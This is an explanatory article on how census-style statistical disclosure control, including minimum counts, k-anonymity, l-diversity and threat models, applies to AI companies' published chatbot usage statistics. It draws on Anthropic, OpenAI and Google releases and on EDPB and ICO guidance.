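# Statistical disclosure control for published AI usage statistics

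## What census agencies learned and what AI companies now publish

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods statistical agencies use to keep published figures from revealing facts about individual people or firms. Census bureaus developed much of it during the twentieth century to protect the households and businesses that answered their questionnaires. AI companies now face the same problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish figures on what people use their chatbots for, drawn from conversations in which users discuss illnesses, debts, legal disputes and business plans.

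A table can identify people even if it leaves out their names. In 2010, a husband and wife lived on Liberty Island, the small island in New York Harbor where the Statue of Liberty stands. The island had so few residents that anyone who knew it could work out whom a table of residents by race described. According to *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*, by the American research organisation Population Reference Bureau (PRB), the US Census Bureau swapped the data of the couple, who were white, with the data of an Asian household. This made the island's published figures wrong, which the Census Bureau accepted to protect the couple's privacy.

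### Records, tables and two kinds of disclosure

An agency starts from microdata, which has one row for each person, household or firm and a column for each answer. It adds up the rows to make tables. Each entry in a table is a cell, and the sums along the edges are totals. Frequency tables count people or firms, while magnitude tables add up amounts such as turnover. AI usage figures are mostly counts, or shares calculated from them, so they are closer to frequency tables.

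A fictional chatbot company counts conversations by topic and region. Its minimum count is 10, so it does not want to publish any cell with fewer than 10 conversations.

| Topic | North | South | Island | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding help | 900 | 700 | 60 | 1,660 |
| Bankruptcy advice | 40 | 25 | 3 | 68 |
| Health questions | 310 | 240 | 22 | 572 |
| Total | 1,250 | 965 | 85 | 2,300 |

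Only the cell for bankruptcy on Island, with 3 conversations, falls below the minimum. It is also the cell most likely to interest the neighbours, who may well know whose shop closed last spring and might guess who had the conversations.

*An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British government statisticians, defines disclosure broadly, as any case where published data give someone new knowledge about another person or organisation. Specialists distinguish identity disclosure from attribute disclosure. Skinner's *Statistical Disclosure Control For Survey Data* says identity disclosure occurs when an intruder links a known individual to an element of the output. Attribute disclosure occurs when the intruder learns a new fact about a person. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*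 (2026) gives an example of each for chatbot data. Showing that a particular named person used Claude, the company's chatbot, to discuss their bankruptcy would be identity disclosure, and inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition would be attribute disclosure.

Attribute disclosure can happen without anyone finding a person's record. If all 85 Island conversations had been about health, anyone who knew that a certain islander was among the people counted would know that the islander had asked about health. A minimum count of 10 would not have prevented this.

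The Census Bureau recognises a third category, inferential disclosure, in which statistics let someone estimate a fact about a person more accurately than before. Almost any useful statistic does this to some extent. *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance* (McKenna and Haubach, 2019) reports that the bureau concentrates on identity disclosure for individuals and households, and on attribute disclosure for individuals, households and businesses.

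Individual records are riskier to publish than tables because each row keeps a person's answers together. In the best-known failure, recounted by McKenna and Haubach, researchers combined supposedly anonymous health insurance data with public voter rolls and picked out the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. Researchers later matched health records in Washington state to news coverage and identified the patient in 35 of 81 cases. The AI usage releases described below contain counts and, in Anthropic's case, short descriptions of groups of conversations, but not the conversations themselves.

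### Why agencies developed these methods

Title 13 of the United States Code forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or establishment supplied. It also limits who inside the bureau may see individual returns. McKenna and Haubach point out that the bureau's legal mandates require it both to publish data and to protect them, without specifying how to balance the two. The bureau also has a practical reason to protect data, because people who expect a leak stop answering. It therefore has to worry about the appearance of disclosure even where none has occurred.

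Small areas caused many of the early disclosure problems. According to a U.S. Census Bureau slide presentation, the bureau stopped publishing some small-area data in 1930, began withholding whole tables in 1970, added data swapping (the method behind the Liberty Island exchange) in 1990, and adopted formal privacy, meaning protection with a mathematical definition, for 2020. Over the same period, it published far more data. After the 2010 census, it published at least 5.4 billion independent statistics on 308 million people, by McKenna and Haubach's count. That is more than seventeen statistics per person, and an intruder can compare each additional table with the rest.

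Business data posed a different problem. If a county has only two firms in an industry, each can subtract its own turnover from the published total to find the other's. Even with more firms, if one accounts for most of the total, the total is a fair estimate of that firm's turnover. The Government Analysis Function therefore tells statisticians to check both how many businesses contribute to a figure and how much the largest contributes. In Britain, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 also sets a legal minimum number of returns.

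One company's establishments may also fall into several cells of the same table. According to *Disclosure Avoidance Practices and Research at the U.S. Census Bureau*, the bureau protects the company as a whole rather than each establishment separately. AI companies face nearly the same problem with chatbot data, since one account can hold hundreds of conversations.

### Counts over fixed labels

AI companies publish usage data in two forms. The simpler one resembles a census table. The company draws up a list of labels, a language model assigns each message to one of them, and the company publishes each label's count or share.

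OpenAI's Signals data draws on a method described in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). An automated tool strips identifying details from each message, and language models then classify it by topic, by whether it concerns paid work, and by whether the user is asking for information, wants something done or is only expressing a view. No human reads the message. According to OpenAI's guide to the first version, the company samples 100,000 messages a month, sorts them into seven broad topics and breaks the results down by age group, type of first name, subscription plan and US state. It merges rare work activities into an "other" category and adds random noise to the counts. The release has since reached version 3.0. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026 and includes only plans that individuals manage themselves, so it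 should mostly exclude the confidential business of large corporate customers.

Google's version has far more labels. *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) maps 14,653,926 interactions from two weeks in April 2026 to more than 800 occupations, 4,000 work tasks and 300 household activities. The labels come from official American classifications, including the one used in the government's survey of how people spend their time. Google's system assigns them less directly than OpenAI's does. It summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries into clusters, and then assigns each cluster to an official category. ATLAS therefore finds groups in the data but reports its findings by categories that already existed.

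A longer list of categories increases the disclosure risk. Seven topics seldom produce a small cell at national level, but crossing 4,000 tasks with the 150 countries in ATLAS would produce 600,000 cells. Even the full 14.7 million interactions would average only about 24 per cell, and most cells would hold fewer because usage is concentrated in certain tasks and in richer countries.

With fixed labels, though, only the numbers can reveal anything about users, because a label such as "Bankruptcy advice" was on the list before any user typed anything.

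### Clusters discovered in the data

In the second form, an algorithm groups similar conversations and a language model names and describes each group, so the company does not choose the categories beforehand. The main example is Anthropic Insights, called Clio until 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies for the system. Each study used roughly 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic then published the aggregate results. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is still the fullest technical account. The models have probably changed since then, but the August 2026 appendix describes the same basic procedure.

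The system first answers a set of questions, called facets, about every conversation. A program can answer some of them, such as the number of turns. A language model answers the rest, such as "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" For open-ended questions, the 2024 prompt sets a limit of two sentences and forbids names, locations, contact details and all proper nouns. Later steps use these short answers instead of the conversations.

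If a facet has numeric or multiple-choice answers, the system tallies them in a frequency table. It clusters open-ended answers. An embedding model first turns each answer into a list of numbers (768 in the 2024 design), which serve as coordinates, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The k-means algorithm then places k centre points among them, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Every conversation ends up in a cluster, even if it resembles no other. Anthropic varies k with the size of the dataset and keeps the exact values secret, because they would help coordinated abusers judge how much activity could pass without forming its own cluster.

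The system then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few distinct accounts. Without the account minimum, one busy user could fill a cluster.

In the 2024 design, a language model then reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, and writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. The prompt instructs the model to make the name specific, but a vague name is usually better for privacy.

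Another model then audits the descriptions and removes every cluster whose text contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information to include anything that could identify a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

The last step builds a hierarchy. The system embeds the cluster names and descriptions and gathers them into neighbourhoods of about 40. A language model then proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a parent and renames the parents to fit their contents. For a run of 100,000 conversations, the paper's cost estimate assumes 1,000 base clusters of 100 conversations each, grouped into 100 middle categories and 10 top ones. The hierarchy makes it easy for researchers, and equally for intruders, to work down from the top categories to the small clusters.

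Tamkin and colleagues trace several conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot transcripts, through the whole process. In one, a user asks why their crew in a Roblox game called Jailbreak would want to play ranked three-against-three matches while the top crews are online. The summary mentions Jailbreak despite the rule against proper nouns. The base cluster is "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", its parent concerns competitive gaming and sports business, and the top category covers media and entertainment. The name of a game is harmless, but the example shows that a language model may not follow an instruction, so the later steps have to catch what the first one misses. The researchers considered formal guarantees difficult to apply to rich text and relied on several imperfect layers of protection, which they tested by experiment.

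### How conversations differ from census returns

A census agency asks everyone the same questions, so it knows which columns hold sensitive answers and can delete the one with names. Chatbot users write whatever they like, paste in résumés and contracts, and describe relatives and colleagues who have never opened an account. In a sample of Claude conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the raw text. Names in conversations aren't confined to a column that a statistician can delete, and an unusual sequence of events can identify a person as surely as a name can.

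A census bureau can design its tables and study their disclosure risks before it collects any data. An AI company that uses an algorithm to discover categories doesn't know them in advance, and the existence of a category can itself disclose information. For example, publishing a cluster about disputes over one rare kind of medical implant reveals that somebody has been having such disputes, regardless of the count reported with it.

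A household normally appears once in a census, but one AI account can contribute many records. In July 2025, ChatGPT was receiving 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 per user, according to Chatterji and colleagues. The 25 conversations about bankruptcy in South are well above the fictional company's minimum, yet they might all come from one person. Counting accounts as well as conversations, as Anthropic does, addresses that case, but not the case of five colleagues at one firm who each have an account.

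Sampling makes this less serious for some releases. Consumer plans handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a monthly sample of 100,000 includes roughly one message in 800,000. The sample will seldom contain two messages from the same account, and nobody can be confident that it includes a given person's message. Survey statisticians have long relied on the same kind of uncertainty. It protects counts much better than text, because a description that fits only one person identifies that person however unlikely they were to be sampled.

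Another difference is that a model writes the labels. Anthropic advises readers to treat cluster names and descriptions as interpretations. In its invented example, a model asked for each user's attitude to running might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running. The company also warns that descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because the model is prompted to favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations. These errors also matter for disclosure, because a false label on a small, recognisable group can harm its members as much as a true one. A publisher cannot rely on misclassification to hide people either, because it does not know which labels are wrong.

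Outsiders can add records to AI usage data more easily than to a census. It is hard to return fifty census forms for households that do not exist, but anyone can open accounts and hold fifty conversations. In principle, an intruder could plant conversations that resemble a target's, push a cluster over the minimum count, and learn about the target from the cluster's description. Anthropic considers this possible but thinks the effort would far outweigh the reward. The planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, cluster tightly together, and pass both automated and human review. The intruder also would not know the sampling window or the researcher's question until the study was over. This judgement is reasonable for one-off studies. But if a publisher reports every month on a known schedule, the intruder would know the window, and if it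 also asks the same questions each time, only sampling and review protect against the attack.

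## Deciding whom to protect, from whom, and against what

The fictional chatbot company set its minimum count at 10 conversations, but nobody can judge whether 10 is enough until the company has decided what it wants to prevent. A count of 10 may hide a user from a stranger but not from a spouse, and all 10 conversations may come from one person. The topic matters too, because a user is unlikely to be harmed if neighbours learn of an interest in swimming but may be badly harmed if they learn of a debt. A publisher has to make this decision before it can choose the amount of noise, the wording of descriptions or the tests to run before release. Security engineers write the decision down as a threat model, which states which harms count, what an attacker knows and what an attacker can do.

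In August 2026, Anthropic published a threat model for the data it shares through Anthropic Insights. The threat model drew on guidance from two privacy regulators, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

### The harms that count

Anthropic identifies four harms. Two, identity linkage and attribute disclosure, match the census categories. Small-group disclosure means attributing a fact to the members of a small, recognisable group, such as a local religious congregation. Organisational disclosure means linking an identifiable organisation to something it has not made public, such as a company's unannounced product plans. Anthropic regards this last harm as a breach of commercial confidentiality rather than personal privacy, but still guards against it.

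Anthropic does not count group-level patterns among anonymous users as a harm. Millions of people are looking for jobs, so reporting that some Claude users are among them exposes no one, and a release without such patterns would be useless to researchers. Anthropic does not count unflattering findings either, such as a cluster showing that many users want advice on cheating on their partners. It treats conversations planted to make a topic look larger as a threat to the research rather than to privacy. It also excludes working out a suppressed count and recognising a widely used software tool from a cluster's description, which might help an intruder but do no harm by themselves.

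### The European test for anonymity

Anthropic wants its released data to be anonymous and assesses each release against three criteria from the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, so the definition is strict. A person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others and so treat them differently, even without knowing their name. In one of the board's examples, many people in a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both.

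- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no combination of attributes that is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. This is the wording of the law firm William Fry.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. Such a conclusion concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data in question rather than on general knowledge.

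Data count as anonymous if they meet all three criteria. If they fail any of them, they need further analysis, because a unique record may still be impossible to link to a person.

Isolation and linkage apply most naturally to data with a row for each person. A release of counts and cluster descriptions has no such rows, so the inference criterion matters most. The EDPB gives the example of a company that surveys its staff and tells each manager only how many team members chose each score from 1 to 5. If the whole team answered and nobody chose more than 3, the manager knows that every member is critical of the company. The 85 Island conversations that were all about health would fail the inference criterion for the same reason.

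The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, not just on average. A successful attack on one person is enough to disqualify the dataset. A publisher of chatbot data therefore has to judge a release by the risk to the user with the most unusual problem.

The EDPB accepted comments on the draft guidelines until 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. In July, the law firm SKW Schwarz pointed out that EU negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a separate package of legal changes, had also touched on the definition of personal data. Anthropic may therefore have to revise the threat model it built partly on the draft.

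### The motivated intruder

Anthropic bases its model of an attacker on the "motivated intruder", whom British publishers must imagine when they test whether data are anonymous. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone, can use resources such as the internet, libraries and public documents, and will ask people who may know more. Its examples include journalists, estranged partners, stalkers and industrial spies, and it lists AI chatbots among the tools they might use. The ICO has marked the guidance as under review because of a data law passed in June 2025.

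Anthropic assumes that an intruder has read everything published with a study, including the questions, the rules for selecting conversations, the sample size and the length of the sampling window. It also assumes that the intruder understands the clustering method and has prompts much like the real ones. Anthropic withholds the exact number of clusters, but its privacy model does not rely on keeping any part of the method secret.

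The intruder can also search the web, news archives, social media, public records, other Anthropic Insights releases and public collections of chatbot transcripts, with help from the most capable AI models. Anthropic gave the outside testers who audited the 2026 release $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more if they needed it. An estranged partner could afford that much, and an industrial spy far more. Anthropic allows for this in principle, because it expects intruders to spend more when the data is more valuable.

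The larger gap is private knowledge, because Anthropic limits outside information to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain. A wife may know which week her husband's shop stopped paying its suppliers, which no stranger could find out. The ICO warns that a person may recognise a family member's incident on a crime map, or a colleague on long-term sick leave in an absence statistic. The EDPB also lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among those who may be able to identify someone. These people are the most likely to recognise a user's circumstances in a cluster description, and they are often the people the user most wants to hide those circumstances from.

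The ICO asks publishers to treat personal knowledge, such as what a relative might know, as a significant risk only if they have a reasonable basis for doing so, beyond a hypothetical possibility. That basis is easy to find for a small cluster about debt or divorce, so reviewers could read its description as the spouse or colleague of someone in the cluster would.

### Narrowing to a short list

Under Anthropic's rules, an intruder may succeed without identifying one individual, by narrowing a cluster to a small set of real, identifiable people. How small the set must be depends on how sensitive the finding is. In Anthropic's example, narrowing a cluster to twenty people is a modest risk if the cluster is about people who like swimming, but a much greater concern if it is about people seeking advice on ending a romantic relationship.

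Suspicion alone can do damage. Even if only one of the twenty had asked for the advice, all twenty partners would have reason to suspect it, and nineteen would be wrong. The ICO is more lenient and does not treat even a correct educated guess as a disclosure unless the guesser has some certainty that the information is about one person and not another. Anthropic's rule suits chatbot topics better, but it specifies no numbers, so outsiders cannot check whether a release complied. A single minimum count can satisfy the rule only if the publisher sets it high enough for the most sensitive topic in the release.

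### Guesses about groups

Published statistics also let people guess about individuals who are not in the data. If usage figures showed that people who ask about bankruptcy often ask about gambling too, a lender might think worse of every bankrupt applicant. Statistical agencies and differential privacy researchers do not count such guesses as disclosure. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a publisher releases.

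The usual example is a study that followed American volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and, according to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), was the first to establish conclusively the link between smoking and cancer. Anyone who knows that a man smokes can now infer that he has a higher risk of cancer, even if he never took part in the study. An older measure of disclosure compares what an intruder knows about a person before and after a release. By that measure, the study violated the privacy of every smoker. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) points out that an agency that wanted to limit this difference would have to suppress the finding that smoking causes cancer.

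The alternative is to compare two versions of the release, one produced from the original data and the other produced by the same method after removing everything about John Smith. If both versions support the same conclusion about Smith, the conclusion comes from other people's records. If only the first supports it, the conclusion depends on Smith's own data. The EDPB offers this comparison as one way to apply its inference criterion, and differential privacy is based on the same idea.

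Hawes, Brassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance*, take the same position for the US Census Bureau. They count an inference as a disclosure risk only if it draws on information leaking from the person's own record. For example, 90% of Maine's population was non-Hispanic White in the 2020 census, so guessing that a randomly chosen resident is non-Hispanic White would be right nine times out of ten, but that guess is not a disclosure risk under their definition. They add that there is typically no objective threshold for how certain an inference from the person's own record must be to count as a disclosure, so each agency has to decide.

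The dispute became public in 2021, when Kenny and colleagues used census figures to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. They found the predictions as accurate with the bureau's new, differentially private figures as with the 2010 data, and concluded that the new figures might not provide universal privacy protection. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) replied that the predictions captured a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and that the prediction for a person could change if they moved across the country. They wrote that to treat the inference about smokers as a violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

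Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, object that when records follow a common pattern, an intruder may accurately predict one person's record from everyone else's, and that an accurate prediction can disclose private information. That person has a fair complaint, since being refused a loan is just as harmful when the lender bases the decision on data about other debtors. But deleting the person's record would not prevent the inference, and the publisher could prevent it only by withholding the finding. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) argues that decisions about the proper uses of statistics should be kept separate from decisions about disclosure. This separation is sensible for AI usage data, provided that someone does consider the uses.

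The argument is less convincing for small communities. Suppose a table shows that 120 of a village's 200 adults asked a chatbot about debts they cannot pay. Removing any one of them would only lower the figure to 119, but the table still gives a lender grounds to suspect everyone in the village. The EDPB exempts inferences drawn from "the population at large", meaning a large group described through a sample, but it does not say how large the group must be. Anthropic counts harm to small identifiable groups and leaves other concerns about groups to the review of each study's design. It has come closest to giving a number in the 2024 instructions for auditing clusters, which mention a village of 100 people and a business of 15. There is no agreed answer for a village of 200, or for 2,000 people with the same rare disease, so a publisher should state the size below which it protects a group.

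### One user with 300 conversations

A publisher that promises to protect "users" still has to choose a unit of protection, which is whatever its method hides the presence of in the data. The choice hardly matters for someone who asks a chatbot one question, but it matters a great deal for a shopkeeper in the fictional company's South region who had 300 of the region's 965 conversations, including 20 of the 25 about bankruptcy.

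| Unit | What the promise hides | What may still show |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Whether the data include one particular question | The rest of that conversation and the other 299 |
| Conversation | Whether the data include one particular discussion of bankruptcy | That the shopkeeper keeps returning to the subject |
| Account | Whether the data include anything from the shopkeeper's account | Conversations from a second account or a spouse's account |
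| Household | Whether the data include anyone living with the shopkeeper | Conversations held by the shop's employees |
| Organisation | Whether the data include any of the shop's accounts | Conversations from the staff's personal accounts |

Removing one conversation lowers the bankruptcy cell from 25 to 24, and a method that hides changes of one will conceal this. Removing all of the shopkeeper's conversations lowers the cell from 25 to 5, which the same method may not conceal. Whether a cell meets a minimum count also depends on the unit being counted. This cell passes a minimum of 10 conversations but fails a minimum of 10 accounts, because the remaining five conversations can come from at most five other accounts.

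European law protects the person. The EDPB defines a record as all the values in the data known to relate to one individual, so the shopkeeper's 300 conversations form a single record. The board adds that a record with more attributes is more likely to be unique. A guarantee that covers only single messages or conversations therefore does not show that the data are anonymous.

An account is usually a chatbot company's closest approximation to a person, although some people have two accounts and some families share one. Protecting households would be harder, because a census form lists who lives together but a chatbot company would have to collect more personal data to find out. Organisations are easy to recognise on business plans but not when employees use personal accounts. Anthropic avoided much of this problem in its 2026 pilot by leaving out data from Team and Enterprise customers and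 from customers who connect their own software to Claude through the API.

Protecting whole accounts makes the figures less accurate, because the method has to hide the busiest user's contribution. A publisher can reduce this loss of accuracy by counting each account only once per cell. South's bankruptcy cell would then have a count of at most six, and the table would show how many accounts asked about bankruptcy instead of how often they asked.

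None of these units protects the people whom users write about. Thirty parents might each ask for help with a complaint about the same teacher. Their cluster would pass a minimum of 10 accounts, yet its description could expose the teacher, who may never have used the chatbot. The publisher has to catch this when it checks the description.

### Sampling as protection

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures from samples, which protect people by leaving most conversations out. Sampling protects occasional users much better than heavy ones. If a company samples a share p of all conversations at random, a user with m conversations has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^m of appearing at least once. With a sample of one conversation in 1,000, someone with one conversation has a 0.1% chance of appearing, while the shopkeeper with 300 has a 26% chance. With a sample of one in 100, the shopkeeper's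 chance rises to 95%.

A topic that is rare in the sample may be common in the population. Suppose a sample of one in 1,000 conversations contains a single one about contesting a stepmother's will. If 1,000 users had such conversations, an intruder who suspects one of them has only a one in 1,000 chance of being right. If only one user did, the intruder has found the author. The published count would be 1 in both cases. A survey agency has to estimate which case applies, because it has answers only from the people it surveyed. A chatbot company that still holds the rest of its traffic can search it for similar conversations before publishing.

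Sampling protects less once an intruder knows that a particular person is in the sample. The EDPB gives the example of a table of diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows those details about a patient may be able to infer the diagnosis, but only if they also know that the patient is in the table. The research institute in the example restricts access to the table and judges that friends and relatives, who might know this, are very unlikely to see even a leaked copy. A company that posts its statistics online cannot assume that friends and relatives won't see them.

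Chatbot users have a different protection, since neither they nor their relatives know which conversations the company sampled. This works well for a small random sample of all traffic and less well for a narrow study. For one pilot study, Anthropic sampled conversations in its coding tool, Claude Code, from around the time of a model release. It included only consumer users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Each restriction shrinks the pool, so a sample of the same size makes up a larger share of it. Someone who knows that a colleague meets all the conditions and uses the tool all day has more reason to think the colleague is in the sample. A publisher can reduce this risk by choosing accounts at random and then taking one conversation from each. Heavy and light users then have the same chance of appearing, but the results describe the typical user instead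 of the typical conversation.

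## Setting minimum counts for cells and clusters

A minimum-count rule allows a publisher to release a cell or cluster only if it contains at least a set number of people, accounts or conversations. Statistical agencies have often set the minimum at 3, because each person in a cell of two can subtract themselves from the count. If a table shows that two people on a small island asked a chatbot about bankruptcy, each of them learns that exactly one other islander asked, and may be able to work out who. With three people in the cell, two would have to share information to isolate the third. More generally, a minimum of m people protects each member from the others unless m − 1 of them pool what they know.

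### Minimum counts and k-anonymity

k-anonymity sounds like the same rule, but Latanya Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, proposed it for files of individual records. The publisher first lists the attributes that an outsider might already know about a person, such as postcode, sex and date of birth. Sweeney calls this set a quasi-identifier, because the attributes identify people mainly in combination. A release is k-anonymous if every combination of these values that occurs in it occurs in at least k records. William Weld's case shows why combinations matter. On the Cambridge voter roll, six people shared the governor's date of birth, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in the right postcode.

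Publishers usually reach the required k by generalising, which means replacing exact values with broader ones. Location is an obvious value to generalise. *A Novel Geographic Partitioning System for Anonymizing Health Care Data* (2015) explains that small regions leave too few matching records in each group, and that enlarging the regions makes the groups larger but reduces geographic detail.

A table can satisfy k-anonymity and still fail a minimum count. Suppose each conversation in the fictional company's table came from a different account, and an outsider knows only which region a user lives in. Island has 85 records, so the release is k-anonymous for any k up to 85, and the company may show the 3 conversations about bankruptcy. Under a minimum count of 10, the company would have to withhold that cell. But if the neighbours know whose shop closed last spring, topic becomes part of the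 quasi-identifier. Only 3 records match both Island and bankruptcy, so the table then fails k-anonymity for any k above 3.

A minimum count can also be more lenient than k-anonymity. The company might publish separate tables by language, age and region in which every cell exceeds 10, although only one user in the data is a Portuguese speaker over 70 in Iceland. None of the tables shows that combination. A file of individual records would show it, so the company could not release that file under k-anonymity.

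It is hard to decide which details of a conversation belong in the quasi-identifier. Somebody may know almost any detail a user mentions, so a cautious publisher would have to include nearly all of them, and hardly any two conversations match on every detail. Tamkin and colleagues use minimum counts instead. Iscenko and colleagues discard every cluster with fewer than 10 unique users and call this "K-anonymization", but it is also a minimum count. Ten users in one cluster may live in ten countries and write in ten languages, and k-anonymity would require at least ten users for each combination of cluster, country and language.

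### The numbers in use

American agencies have never agreed on a single minimum count. The *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, 2005) found that some required at least 5 respondents in a cell and others 3. Health agencies set higher minimums. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services forbids users of its patient data to publish a cell of 1 to 10, or a percentage that would reveal one. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withholds state and county death counts below 10 in its public database, CDC WONDER. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics asks researchers who use its secure data service to keep every count at 10 or above. These numbers are largely conventions, and none comes from a calculation of how likely an intruder is to succeed.

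AI companies often publish shares of conversations, so the rule about percentages matters for them. If a company reports that 0.3% of 1,000 conversations were about bankruptcy, readers can work out that the count was 3.

AI publishers' minimums vary more widely than those of agencies. Some of the numbers below come from the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which describes 1 million Claude conversations by country and task, and *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), which analyses 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

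| Source | What must meet the minimum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT | A group defined by employment or education | 100 users |
| *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* | A country | 50 users |
| Iscenko and colleagues, ATLAS | A cluster | 10 users |
| *Anthropic Economic Index report* | A country, or a task within a country | 15 conversations and 5 accounts |
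| *Anthropic Economic Index report* | A cluster of similar requests | 500 conversations and 250 accounts |
| Anthropic, 2026 pilot | A cluster, or the overlap of two clusters | Not stated in the threat model |

The 2025 Economic Index required fifty times as many accounts for a cluster as for a cell with a fixed label. This is sensible because a language model writes each cluster's description from what users said, and the description may reveal more than the count does.

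OpenAI's 100-user rule covers the employment and education data that a vendor compiled from public sources for about 130,000 users. The researchers could analyse the data only in a data clean room, a system that runs approved calculations without showing anyone the other side's records. OpenAI's data partner approved only code whose output cells met the minimum. If the data contained 99 anaesthesiologists, the output would place them in a suppressed category or a broader one, such as medical professionals. Outside enforcement is a strength because the researchers could not lower the minimum to keep an interesting result.

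One caption in the ChatGPT paper gives the threshold as 100 observations, although the main text twice specifies users. One of the paper's samples contains 1.58 million messages from 130,000 users, about 12 each, so eight typical users could be enough to meet a threshold of 100 messages.

Anthropic also uses minimums of 200 conversations per country and 100 per US state. The Economic Index report attributes these to statistical uncertainty rather than privacy. In a random sample of 200 conversations, a topic with a 10% share has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so rankings of small countries would mostly reflect chance. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for a later release extends the 100-conversation minimum to regions worldwide, but says the company applies both minimums when it adds outside data, such as population figures, and not to the raw file. The raw file can therefore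 include smaller places, which only the privacy minimum protects. The CDC also uses separate minimums, withholding death counts below 10 for privacy and marking death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths as unreliable.

The stage at which a publisher applies a minimum count matters as much as the count itself. ATLAS discards small clusters before it maps the rest to official tasks, but a cluster of 10 users may include only one from a given country. A table of tasks by country could still show that one user, so the publisher also needs to check the finished cells. *PriPeARL* (2018) describes the same problem in LinkedIn's reports to advertisers. An advertisement aimed at senior directors in the United States who studied at Cornell would reach several thousand members, enough to pass a minimum audience size. But the report also breaks down clicks by company, and a company may employ only one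 such director, whose clicks the report could then reveal.

Minimum counts from different releases are hard to compare without the sampling rate. A minimum of 100 users in a sample of 130,000 is one in 1,300. If the sample were representative, which Chatterji and colleagues doubt, a group of that size would correspond to more than half a million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in July 2025. A minimum of 100 applied to data on all 700 million would protect users far less.

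Anthropic is less open about the minimums in its current system. The threat model for the 2026 pilot gives no minimum number of conversations or accounts. Neither does the help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, where Anthropic promises only "a meaningful diversity of users and inputs". In the June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. It grouped small occupations with similar ones for privacy, but the report's main text does not define "small".

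Anthropic would lose little by publishing its minimums, and outsiders could then check whether they suit the sensitivity of the topics. An attacker could learn from a published minimum how many fake accounts would be enough to create a cluster, but Anthropic's threat model already assumes that the attacker knows the whole method. Anyone can also see from the smallest cluster in a release that the minimum is no higher than that cluster's size.

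### When everyone in a large cell shares the secret

A higher minimum does nothing for the islanders if all 85 Island conversations are about health.

Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues (2007), in *l-Diversity*, found the same weakness in k-anonymity and called it homogeneity. In their example, Alice knows that her neighbour Bob is in hospital, along with his age and postcode. The hospital has released a 4-anonymous file in which four records match him. Alice cannot tell which record is Bob's, but all four patients have cancer, so she learns that Bob has cancer.

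They proposed l-diversity, which requires every group of matching records to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. The simplest version counts different values. A stricter version uses entropy, which measures how evenly the records are spread across the values. If p_s is the share of the group with value s, then −Σ p_s log p_s must be at least log l. With topic as the sensitive attribute, the original Island column has three topics and is 3-diverse by the simple count. But 60 of its 85 conversations are about coding, so its entropy is only log 2.04 and it fails the stricter test for l = 3.

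Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) objected in *t-Closeness* that even a diverse group can reveal sensitive information about its members. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients have tested positive for a virus, but half of the patients in one small group have. With only two possible results, that group is as diverse as it can be. Yet anyone who knows that a patient belongs to it can raise their estimate of that patient's chance of infection from 1% to 50%.

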